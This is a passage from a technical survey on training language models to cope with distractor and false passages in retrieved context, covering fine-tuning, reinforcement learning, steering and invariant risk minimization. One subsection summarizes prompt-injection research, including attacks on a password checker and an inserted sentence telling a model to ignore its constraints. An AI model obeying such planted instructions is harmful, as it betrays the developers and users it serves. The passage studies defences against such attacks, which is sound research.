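The gains also come mainly from prompts with no useful passage. On the Hard test, when all five passages were useless, the 8B model answered 39.0% of questions correctly after Hard training and 25.6% after Retrieve training. When one of the five was useful, the figures were 57.6% and 54.7%. The instructions tell the model to answer from the passages, so part of what it learns may be that it can answer from memory when none of them is useful.

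The benefit is broader for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. With one useful passage among four hard distractors, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 54.0% after Hard training and 47.8% after Retrieve training. On TriviaQA, the figures were 79.9% and 73.8%. This is better evidence that a model has learned to pick out good passages at high contamination.

None of the tests uses only good passages, so any loss of accuracy on clean context is uncertain. The closest case is a reranked list that contains the answer, where the 8B model scores 63.6% without training, 68.9% after Rerank training and 61.2% after Hard training. So Hard training can leave a model slightly worse than no training when search works well.

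These results may differ from the math results because the hard examples require different things. The math problems always contain the information the model needs, and harder ones demand more careful reading. But half of the Hard retrieval examples contain no useful passage, which rewards the model for relying on memory. This would be easy to test by keeping the difficult passages in training but always including a useful one.

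### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All the training described so far was supervised. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters that reason at length before answering. The training set combines math, code, science, conversation and safety tasks. Some examples have distractors, some have a helpful document that gives background without the answer, some have both, and some neither.

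The eleven test benchmarks cover retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each test adds one kind of distractor: random documents, unrelated chat history, or useless text written to look relevant. The random documents and chats come from different collections than those used in training.

One version of reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. The other also rewards the model when a second model judges that its reasoning quotes or paraphrases the helpful material. The scores are harmonic means over the benchmarks, which give extra weight to the lowest results.

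| Model and test distractors | Untuned | Supervised | Answer reward | Answer and passage rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat history | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, relevant-looking text | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat history | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
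| Qwen3-30B, relevant-looking text | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The 44.6 in the first row was recalculated from the eleven individual scores. The paper reports 55.5, which is too high to be either the harmonic or the ordinary mean of those scores and more than doubles the apparent gain.

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. The individual scores support this explanation. The 30B model fell from 60.1 to 38.4 on competition math with random documents added, which looks more like damage to its mathematical reasoning than a failure to ignore documents. Supervised training worked for Amiraz and colleagues, but their models gave short answers to factual questions and had no long reasoning process for the training to damage.

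Reinforcement learning helped, but larger models gained less. With both rewards, the 30B model improved by 1.1 to 2.8 points. Percentages can give a different impression, especially for the 8B model, whose reported 306% gain on relevant-looking text is a rise in mean score from 6.3 to 25.6. The untuned mean is so low largely because the model scored 0.8 on one tool-use benchmark.

The 4B model's starting point is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, an untuned Qwen3-4B scores 45.2 with random documents, slightly more than the trained model in the table. The two untuned baselines may come from different versions or settings of the model, but the size of the improvement depends on which one is right.

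Most of the test distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the reinforcement learning runs limited prompts to 4,096. Some of the learned resistance therefore carried over to much longer distractors than any in training. However, the study does not vary length and r separately.

Lee and colleagues report that training with both rewards improved performance on clean prompts. They suggest this is because the training data included clean examples and because learning to ignore distractors also improves reading in general.

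### A curriculum over subtasks

A curriculum changes what a model practices as it learns. *ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that divides the work into three subtasks: deciding whether to search, labeling each retrieved document, and answering. The model first goes through supervised training on worked examples of all three, then practices them one at a time with reinforcement learning. This differs from the obvious curriculum for contamination, which would start at low ratios and work up.

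A scheduler chooses the next subtask according to recent progress, which it measures as

progress = |current reward − best earlier reward|

Because this is an absolute value, a subtask also gets more practice when performance on it gets worse, which helps limit forgetting. The scheduler also adds some random exploration. With three subtasks and 857 training rounds, the published formula keeps each subtask's probability of being chosen at about 5.5% or higher.

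For document labeling, the reward is tanh(6m), where m is the probability the model gives the correct label minus the probability it gives the most probable wrong label. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the reward is 0.54. A margin of 0.5 gives almost the full reward of 1. The model therefore gets feedback on how sure it was as well as on whether the label was right.

ARMOR also departs from the usual method, group relative policy optimization, which scores each attempt against others on the same prompt. ARMOR instead compares attempts across the whole batch of questions. It makes two attempts per question by default, and when there are only three possible labels, both will often be the same. Under the usual method, the difference between their scores would then be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

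Wang and colleagues trained on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that each take several facts to answer. They tested on both sets and on HotpotQA, which was not used in training. GPT-5 graded the answers.

| Model and test set | Ordinary RAG | Best other method | ARMOR after supervised stage | Full ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MuSiQue | 24.0 | 32.0 | 38.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 45.1 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 57.7 |
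| Llama-3.2-3B, MuSiQue | 16.0 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 50.3 | 60.1 | 45.7 | 66.9 |

ARMOR's advantage is smaller on the unfamiliar questions in HotpotQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, it leads the best other method by 22.7 points on MuSiQue but by only 2.3 on HotpotQA. Supervised training alone left the Llama model below ordinary RAG on HotpotQA, and reinforcement learning then added 21 points. This fits the results from Lee and colleagues, although in ARMOR the supervised and reinforcement learning stages build on each other.

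A separate test fixed the number of documents at five and varied the noise ratio from 0% to 100%. ARMOR still scored 69% at a ratio of 80%, while the other methods fell sharply. At 100%, it did about as well as answering without documents, or better. The training documents come from a retriever and contain varying amounts of noise, so this flat curve does not show how ARMOR would do at a ratio absent from training. ARMOR did better than the other methods overall, but the published description gives no exact score at 0%, so it is hard to say how much accuracy ARMOR loses on clean context.

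ARMOR's results also depend on how subtasks are scheduled. Qwen3-1.7B averages 63.9 over the three question sets with full ARMOR, 48.1 when subtasks are chosen at random, and 33.5 when they are practiced in a fixed order. The last two scores are below the 52.2 the model reached before reinforcement learning, so a poor schedule can undo some of the earlier training.

### Whether a model should judge passages explicitly

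These studies disagree about whether a model should write out its judgment of the passages before it answers. Shen and colleagues think this step can be unnecessary. Their models learned from final answers alone and almost completely ignored useless context on easier datasets. Writing out the judgment takes extra time, requires labeled training data, and can spoil the answer if the judgment is wrong.

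Lee and colleagues argue that final answers provide too little information. A model may answer correctly from memory without having read the right passage, and it is impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone whether a distractor caused it. Adding a reward for finding the helpful material raised the 30B model's scores by 0.2 to 2.1 points and the smaller models' scores by more. But their supervised models, which also learned to reproduce the helpful material along with the answer, did badly, so writing out the evidence is not enough by itself.

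Other results are mixed. In RAFT, training the model to explain its answer with direct quotations raised its score from 25.6 to 35.3 on HotpotQA but slightly lowered it on one of three programming datasets. Wang and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Note, which writes notes on each document before answering. It scored 10 points higher than ordinary RAG with Qwen3-1.7B but 4 points lower with Llama-3.2-3B. The latter result is the kind of error that Shen and colleagues warn about.

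The studies disagree partly because they test different skills. Shen and colleagues' models only had to decide whether to use the context as a whole. A gap still remained on questions that needed several passages or referred back to an earlier conversation, and Shen and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly. ARMOR's questions all require several facts, often from prompts that mix good and bad documents. Selecting passages matters much more there, so it seems reasonable to expect training on it directly to help more.

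Yang and colleagues offer a third option, which is to check the reasoning instead of the context. They trained a second model to score partial solutions, then had the solver propose several next steps and continue from the highest-scoring one. This raised the hard-trained model's score from 18.6% to 24.2% on problems of 16 to 22 steps, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the lengths it had trained on. The checker helped more where the solver was weaker, but the method requires generating many steps that are then discarded.

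A direct comparison would train two models on the same prompts at one contamination ratio, give only one of them passage labels, and test both across all ratios. None of these studies makes this comparison. ARMOR comes closest with a version that rewards only final answers, but that version starts from a model whose supervised training already included document labels.

Even if explicit judgments add little accuracy, they are useful for studying ratio shift because researchers can measure separately how often a model misjudges a passage and how often it judges correctly but answers wrongly. If the first kind of error stays constant as r changes and the second grows, more practice at labeling passages is unlikely to help.

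## Shortcuts that fail on new formats, domains and kinds of contamination

A model can do well on contaminated prompts without having learned to judge passages. For example, if the useful passage always comes first in training, a model can score perfectly by reading only that passage. This is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for a reason that may not hold at test time. Some shortcuts, such as sorting passages by source name, work at every contamination ratio but fail when the format, the source of the text or the kind of bad content changes the cue.

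### Four shortcuts and how to expose them

| Shortcut | How training can reward it | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The useful passage tends to be in the same place | Move the same passages around, or put neutral text in front of them |
| Style or source tag | One language model writes all the bad passages, or they all name disreputable sources | Swap the tags, or have the same language model reword the good passages without changing the facts |
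| Dataset of origin | Useful and useless contexts come from different collections | Test both kinds of context from each collection |
| Agreement with the majority | True passages outnumber false ones in every prompt | Let false passages outnumber true ones on questions the model can answer from memory |

Each test changes the suspected cue but not the correct answer, so a model that judges passages by their content should score about the same. Training at several ratios could discourage a model from trusting whatever most passages say, but only if false passages outnumber true ones at some of those ratios.

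Untuned models are already sensitive to order, as in the *MISLEADQA* experiments, so a drop in the tuned model's score is not enough to show that training created the shortcut. It is more useful to compare that drop with the untuned model's.

### Abstaining by dataset

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a shortcut. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer when the context contains enough information and to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't. The training questions came from two sources, one with multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, and one with single-hop questions, which need only one passage.

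In one version of the training data, all the multi-hop questions had sufficient context and all the single-hop questions had insufficient context, and another version reversed this. In both, a model could earn a high reward by recognizing the type of question without checking whether the context contained the answer. A paired version included each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with insufficient context.

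The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B made each kind of mistake, in percent.

| Training data | Multi-hop: answers without enough context | Multi-hop: abstains despite enough context | Single-hop: answers without enough context | Single-hop: abstains despite enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
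| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

The model trained on sufficient single-hop and insufficient multi-hop contexts refused nearly every multi-hop question that it had enough information to answer. A test set built like the training data would have missed this problem, because the model answered 91.6% of answerable single-hop questions correctly and abstained on 96.7% of unanswerable multi-hop ones.

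Mismatched data did not harm every model this much. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model answered a question correctly with sufficient context and also abstained without it. On this stricter measure, mismatched training improved Qwen3-4B over the untuned model in seven of eight comparisons. Paired training still did better than either mismatched version for all four models on all four test sets.

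Two of those test sets came from ConFiQA, which was not used in training. Paired training raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict score there from 45.1% to 76.0% on passages with real facts, and from 19.1% to 42.4% on passages that contradict them. This is good evidence of transfer to a new dataset, but it has two weaknesses.

First, paired data differs from mismatched data in two ways. In paired data, each question appears with both kinds of context, and each dataset contains both kinds. An experiment that used different questions for each kind of context, but took both kinds from both datasets, would show whether the pairing itself matters.

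The other weakness is that a model could learn to abstain when it notices traces of rewriting. Qwen3-32B rewrote the passages for the single-hop and ConFiQA questions to remove the answer, while the sufficient versions kept their original wording, so this shortcut would work on ConFiQA too. Rewording the sufficient passages with Qwen3-32B would test for it. The shortcut cannot explain the gains on multi-hop questions, whose insufficient contexts have one passage swapped for an irrelevant one.

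The share of training examples with insufficient context also mattered, and models did best when it was about half. When every example had insufficient context, the models mostly abstained and the strict score fell to zero. When every example had sufficient context, both Llama models answered every unanswerable question.

### Recognizing the task instead of the role

To resist planted instructions, a model must follow the developer's instructions and treat other text as data. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied whether fine-tuning teaches this distinction. They used two roles: the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and the user's message, which the model should only process.

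Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be read either as a request to answer or as text to process. In one, the system prompt sets the task of classifying a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality. The training data contained no attacks, so the model could not memorize what attacks look like.

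The training raised the share of correct responses from 10% to 90% on one set of attacks against a password checker. But on two other sets the share rose only from 4% to 33%, and the model still obeyed some simple requests in the user's message, such as a grammar check.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. A model that distinguished the roles should have changed its output, but the output stayed largely the same. The model had learned to perform certain types of task wherever they appeared. With swapped examples added to the training data, the two scores that had been 33% rose to 96% and 72%.

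The retrained model used a different shortcut. It did well when the key instruction opened the system prompt, but not when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. In one test, inserting a few such sentences before the key instruction cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%, while inserting them after it lowered accuracy much less.

The meaning of the extra sentences could have confused the model, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting meaningless tokens and, separately, changing only the position numbers the model uses to track word order. Accuracy fell in both cases. The model apparently treated text near the start of the prompt as instructions and gave everything after it equal weight.

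The proposed remedy is to leave a gap in the position numbers between the system and user tokens. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token goes to position k + 1 + d, where d is 256 or 512, and the order within each role stays the same. The gap marks each token's role more clearly. With the original training data, it raised Llama's two 33% scores to 62% and 37% but lowered the 90% score to 85%.

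Wang and colleagues argue that adding data to fix each shortcut leads to an endless cycle of finding and patching. The warning seems right, but swapped examples worked much better than the gap against the shortcut they targeted. The two methods also work well together. With the swapped data, the gap made both Llama and Gemma more resistant to the position shortcut than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when that fine-tuning included prompts with inserted text.

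Another of their experiments suggests that safety training can make a model respond more to an instruction's wording and less to who wrote it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to prioritize system instructions, then added a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints. The model refused the user's request 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, where a developer is entitled to change the rules. The untuned model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively.

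### Distractor training in new domains

Shortcuts can also involve the answers. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025), Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues fine-tuned models on 450,000 general-knowledge questions, each with five retrieved passages. They tested the models on other subjects, including biomedicine, finance, course syllabi and technical support.

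Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score from 65% to 71% on general questions but lowered it from 61% to 49% on questions that need long answers. Much of this loss probably came from answer style, because most of the training answers were a few words long. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 42% on long-answer questions after training on short answers, but 61% when Misrahi and colleagues trained it on fuller answers written by Mistral-7B. A model may therefore fail in a new domain for reasons largely unrelated to how it handles bad passages.

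They also trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B with distractors by replacing the lowest-ranked passages with random documents. They tested three changes to the context: replacing four of the five passages with random documents, removing the reranker (the second model that reorders search results), and retrieving twenty passages instead of five. The table shows each model's score under normal conditions and the percentage of that score that remained after each change. The first number in each cell is for general questions and the second is for biomedical, technical and financial ones.

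| Llama-3.2-1B | Normal score | Kept with four random documents | Kept without reranker | Kept with twenty passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53 / 58 | 96 / 88 | 96 / 96 | 99 / 100 |
| Short answers | 65 / 49 | 83 / 91 | 93 / 96 | 95 / 96 |
| Short answers and distractors | 61 / 48 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 98 / 97 |
| Full answers | 64 / 63 | 87 / 83 | 93 / 93 | 95 / 96 |
| Full answers and distractors | 60 / 61 | 98 / 94 | 94 / 94 | 91 / 91 |

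Training with random documents raised the share kept against random documents by 7 to 11 points. Its effect on the other two changes ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5. With full answers, distractor training made the model worse at handling twenty passages.

The untuned model often kept more of its score than the tuned ones, and Misrahi and colleagues describe it as more robust overall. But its normal score on general questions was also lower. Multiplying the normal score by the share kept gives a rough estimate of accuracy after each change. With four random documents, the estimate is about 51% for the untuned model in both groups of questions, compared with 59% and 57% for the model trained on full answers and distractors. So the tuned model is still the better choice under that kind of noise. With twenty passages, though, distractor training makes the full-answer model 5 or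 6 points worse.

One likely reason for the poor transfer is that a model can dismiss random documents by topic, but not the on-topic passages without the answer that appear in a longer list of search results. The model may also have learned to rely on whatever came first, if the random documents stayed at the bottom of the list during training. Shuffling the passages in training would prevent this.

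### From one kind of bad content to another

Schumacher, Haji and colleagues (2024), in *Context Matters*, come closest to directly testing whether resistance to one kind of bad content protects against another. They used questions about dated events in news archives and had GPT-3.5 write a relevant passage for each. They made altered passages by replacing the dates with random ones. Irrelevant passages covered another subject. They trained a separate copy of each model on each kind of context and tested every copy on every kind.

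The table shows how often the answers of Llama-3-8B contained the correct one, in percent.

| Context in training | No context | Relevant | Altered dates | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.9 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 16.0 |
| Relevant | 21.6 | 80.7 | 72.5 | 1.3 |
| Altered dates | 21.1 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 1.5 |
| Irrelevant | 23.9 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Mixture of all four | 24.0 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 23.0 |

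Training on altered passages did not protect the model against irrelevant ones. The model scored 1.5% with an irrelevant passage and 21.1% with none. Training on irrelevant passages caused the opposite failure, and the model scored about the same whether or not the passage contained the answer. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, but Gemma-7B was less extreme. After training on irrelevant passages, Gemma-7B still answered 55.2% of questions correctly when given relevant ones.

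These models seem to have learned a fixed policy of either trusting the passage or ignoring it, and such a policy can carry over very well to new formats. Schumacher and colleagues report that models trained to ignore a passage placed after the question could still ignore it completely when it came before. A model that still resists contamination in a new format is therefore not necessarily judging the passage well.

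The result is weaker evidence about transfer between two kinds of harmful passage. The model should use an altered passage, which usually still contains the answer because only the dates are wrong, but it should ignore an irrelevant one. A better test would train on a mixture of good and irrelevant passages and test on false ones, then train on good and false passages and test on irrelevant ones. The model trained on the mixture in the table did nearly as well as the best specialized model on every test, but its training included all four conditions.

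Even studies with several kinds of bad passage tend not to hold one out for testing. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to rank down passages with fabricated facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning, and tested it on the same three kinds. They warn that such training can overfit to known kinds, and they do not claim that theirs generalizes to new ones. Their data labels each passage by kind, so it would be simple to train on two kinds and test on the third.

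Some indirect evidence suggests that varied training data helps. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform a narrow set of tasks and refuse everything else, then tested them on types of request that were not in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the refused requests in training were diverse, but Circuit Breakers did better when they were not. Circuit Breakers changes the model's internal representation of unwanted requests so that the model can no longer respond to them normally.

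Yunis and colleagues normally used 2,048 refused requests, divided evenly among the types, so the benefit probably comes from variety rather than extra data. This is only an analogy, though, because refusing a whole request is easier than answering from a prompt with some bad passages.

### Steering a model toward its context

Steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it. While the model reads a prompt, steering adds a fixed vector w to one of its internal representations h:

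h ← h + αw

The steering vector comes from examples of wanted and unwanted behavior, and the number α sets how strongly it is applied. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) used steering to make models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, which is useful when the passage is more up to date than the training data.

They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the intended setting, every method raised the rate at which models gave the passage's answer, by 8 to 27 percentage points. Accuracy without a passage changed little.

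When the passage was a distractor, steering reduced accuracy by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. For example, the distractor for a question about who won the 1994 college basketball championship names the 1996 winner. Before steering, distractors barely affected Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 49% without a passage and 46% with a distractor. After steering, it scored between 21% and 25% with a distractor.

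This happened even though Goyal and Daumé included control examples meant to preserve the model's use of memory. Those examples had no passage, so they taught the model to rely on memory when there was nothing to read, but not to reject a passage that fails to answer the question. Schumacher and colleagues' models trained on relevant passages have the same weakness, which suggests that the cause is the choice of examples more than the steering. Adding distractors to the control examples would test this.

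### A gate that decides when to intervene

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, also change a model's internal representations, but they add a gate that decides how strongly to do so for each input:

h ← h + g(h) · Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. The rest of the added term is a learned correction limited to a few directions (four in the experiments). The original model stays frozen, and only the gate and the correction are trained. Together they have about 37,000 parameters for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which itself has 6.7 billion.

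The training data came from 100 questions the model could answer from memory and 100 it could not. For questions the model could answer, the gate learned to open when the passage was false or unhelpful and to stay closed when the passage agreed with the model's memory. For the other questions, the passage was always helpful and the gate learned to stay closed. The table shows percent accuracy on new questions from the same source.

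| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Known answer, long false passage | Known answer, on-topic unhelpful passage | Unknown answer, long helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 25.3 | 44.6 | 97.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 27.4 | 47.3 | 89.8 |
| Correction without gate | 45.4 | 67.7 | 88.4 |
| Correction with gate | 61.2 | 68.9 | 97.0 |

Without the gate, the correction improved results on bad passages but lowered them by almost 9 points on helpful ones. The gate removed nearly all of that drop. This makes sense because a correction that is always on has to suit every input. Ordinary steering has the same weakness.

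The gated model's gains carried over to new datasets, but only with kinds of bad passage it had trained on. On false passages from another collection, its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 62.5%, while LoRA fine-tuning on the same 200 questions reduced accuracy to 37.5%. On Natural Questions, the gated model gained about 10 points with on-topic unhelpful passages and 24 with random ones.

The accuracy figures for false passages may not measure how often the model rejects the passage. When the passage contradicts the model's memory, the target response gives both answers and points out the conflict. A response can therefore include the correct answer, and help a careful reader, without rejecting the false one.

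The experiments also don't test false passages on questions the model can't answer from memory. In the training data, such questions always come with helpful passages, which trains the model to rely on the passage in those cases. Because each prompt has only one passage, r is always 0% or 100%. Zeng and colleagues leave relationships between several passages to future work, so it remains unknown whether a gate could suppress three bad passages in a prompt without affecting two good ones.

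## Using ratios as training environments: invariant risk minimization

A developer who knows which shortcut a model uses can rebalance the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did by pairing each question with both kinds of context. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for shortcuts that nobody has identified. It compares several training environments and is designed to keep only the features whose relationship to the correct answer is the same in all of them. A developer can set contamination ratios exactly and use each one as an environment. However, if every training ratio is below one half, trusting the majority of passages works in every environment, so IRM has no basis for discarding that rule.

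### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a model that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the model can learn the background instead of the animal and then fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows are on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is not stable. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together discards this information.

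IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment e, the objective is

min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over w′ of Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) for every training environment e

The sum rewards accuracy, and the constraint requires w to be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately. If the features include the background, the best classifier gives grass more weight in the second country than in the first, so no single w can satisfy the constraint.

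Solving this exactly means running an inner optimization for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

min over Φ of Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1]² }

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the predictions there are underconfident or overconfident, and the penalty is positive. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller penalty.

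### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They labeled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then colored each image red or green, with one color corresponding to each label. The color disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% at test.

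| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without color | 75 | 75 |

Ordinary training relies on color because color is the better predictor in both training environments. Compared with ordinary training, IRMv1 scores almost 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher at test. Its test score is somewhat inflated, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that this gave IRMv1 a significant advantage over ordinary training.

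Kamath and colleagues also reduce the task to two binary inputs, which makes the penalty easy to calculate. If the label, digit class and color are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label, the derivative in the penalty is the average of prediction × (prediction − label).

A rule that predicts 0.7 × color has a derivative of −0.07 where color is wrong 10% of the time and +0.07 where it is wrong 20% of the time. It is too cautious in the first environment and too confident in the second, and its squared derivatives sum to 0.0098. A rule that predicts 0.5 × digit has a derivative of zero in both environments. The digit rule has a higher total loss, 0.75 compared with 0.51, so it beats the color rule only if λ is above about 25.

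### A share of the dataset or a share of the prompt

Contamination resembles Colored MNIST in that the usefulness of a cue depends on a number the developer controls. The important difference is what that number describes. In Colored MNIST, the 10%, 20% and 90% are properties of datasets. Every combination of digit and color occurs in all three environments, and only the frequencies change. The test distribution is even a weighted sum of the training distributions:

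P₉₀ = 8P₂₀ − 7P₁₀

A rule that predicts labels from color has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments. Its error rate at test is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, so the two training error rates are enough to predict its failure.

Each prompt has a single contamination ratio, so datasets at r = 20%, 40% and 80% share no prompts, and no weighted sum of the first two can produce the third.

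The lack of overlap also weakens IRM's constraint, which compares environments only on feature values they share. If the representation includes how many passages disagree with the rest, prompts at r = 20% and r = 40% never have the same features. The model can then apply a different rule at each ratio without violating the constraint. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially.

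### Following the majority at 20% and 40%

For example, each prompt could contain five passages about which of two albums has a certain song, with all the false passages naming the same wrong album. The two training environments have r = 20% and r = 40%, so a majority of four or three passages names the true album. At test, r = 80%, and only one passage does.

Compare a rule that follows the majority with one that judges each passage's content and is wrong on 10% of questions at every ratio:

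| Rule | Error at 20% (training) | Error at 40% (training) | Error at 80% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge the content | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The majority answer is correct in both training environments, so the same classifier is optimal in both and IRM's constraint holds. The IRMv1 penalty is zero because the prediction always matches the label. Both rules are invariant across the training data, so the first term of the objective favors the majority rule, which has lower loss. Group DRO would also choose the majority rule. Adding environments with 0%, 10% or 30% contamination would not change this, since the majority is right in all of them.

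A linear model might avoid this failure. If its only feature is the average vote, coded as +1 for one album and −1 for the other, that average is 0.6 times the correct label at r = 20% and 0.2 times the label at r = 40%. The best multiplier is therefore 1.67 at r = 20% and 5 at r = 40%, which violates the constraint. But a neural network can easily round the average vote to +1 or −1, which removes the violation.

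### Adding an environment past one half

Suppose the developer adds training data at r = 60%, where the false album wins by three to two. Following the majority now fails in one environment, so IRM has to reject it as a general rule. But four-to-one votes still occur only at r = 20%, where the majority is always right. A model could use content to decide close votes and still follow the majority in lopsided ones. It would do well at all three training ratios but fail completely at 80%.

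To rule out the majority as a predictor for a given split, training has to include both r and 1 − r. In this example, that means training at 80%, so that ratio is no longer unseen. If the two ratios also have equal weight, the vote carries no information about the answer, and ordinary training doesn't reward using it either. IRM therefore adds little beyond reweighting the data.

Random replacement suits IRM better. Suppose each of the five passages is independently bad with a probability of 20% in the first environment and 40% in the second. The majority is then wrong in 5.8% of prompts in the first and 31.7% in the second. At a probability of 80%, it is wrong in 94.2%. This closely resembles Colored MNIST, because the replacement probability is a property of the dataset. A three-to-two majority has odds of 4 to 1 of being right in the first environment and 1.5 to 1 in the second, so IRM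 can detect that the vote is unreliable.

A result by Kamath and colleagues supports this. They proved that if the probability of every possible input is an analytic function of one parameter, the original form of IRM can identify which features are invariant from almost any two values of that parameter. The proof requires a finite set of inputs, and continuity alone is not enough. Random replacement meets the analyticity condition because the probability of each prompt is a polynomial in the replacement probability, and polynomials are analytic.

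The drawback is that random replacement already puts prompts with mostly false passages in the training data. At a replacement probability of 40%, about 8% of prompts have exactly four bad passages. Testing at 80% therefore changes only how often each kind of prompt appears, which is an easier problem than a ratio the model never saw. Also, if the model knows nothing about the song, it has no basis for an answer once it discards the vote.

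One experiment suggests that training on ratios both above and below one half may not be enough for IRM to work in practice. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each digit label comes in two colors, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a model trained on gray images worked perfectly. The comparison to contaminated context is loose because the ratio in this experiment is between two colors of the same label.

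### More shortcuts than environments

IRM can also fail when the environments do vary every shortcut. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes data with two kinds of feature. Invariant features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while environmental features have an average value for each label that changes between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

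If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. With no more environments than environmental features, there is generally a predictor that uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so solving the IRM problem perfectly gives the wrong answer. In some cases, a predictor that uses only environmental features does better than the best invariant predictor in every training environment.

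An example with two shortcuts shows why. Suppose a passage's source name predicts that the passage is good with strength 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, while its position in the prompt predicts this with strength 0 in A and 1 in B. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has strength 1 in both environments, so it looks invariant. A third environment in which both cues have strength 1 would show that it isn't, because the sum would have strength 2 there.

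Removing fifty such shortcuts would require 51 environments, but a prompt with twenty segments has only 21 possible ratios. Even all 21 would help only against shortcuts whose usefulness depends on the ratio. Sorting passages by source name can work equally well at every ratio, and it would then pass IRM's test no matter how many ratios the training includes. Removing that shortcut would require environments that vary the source names.

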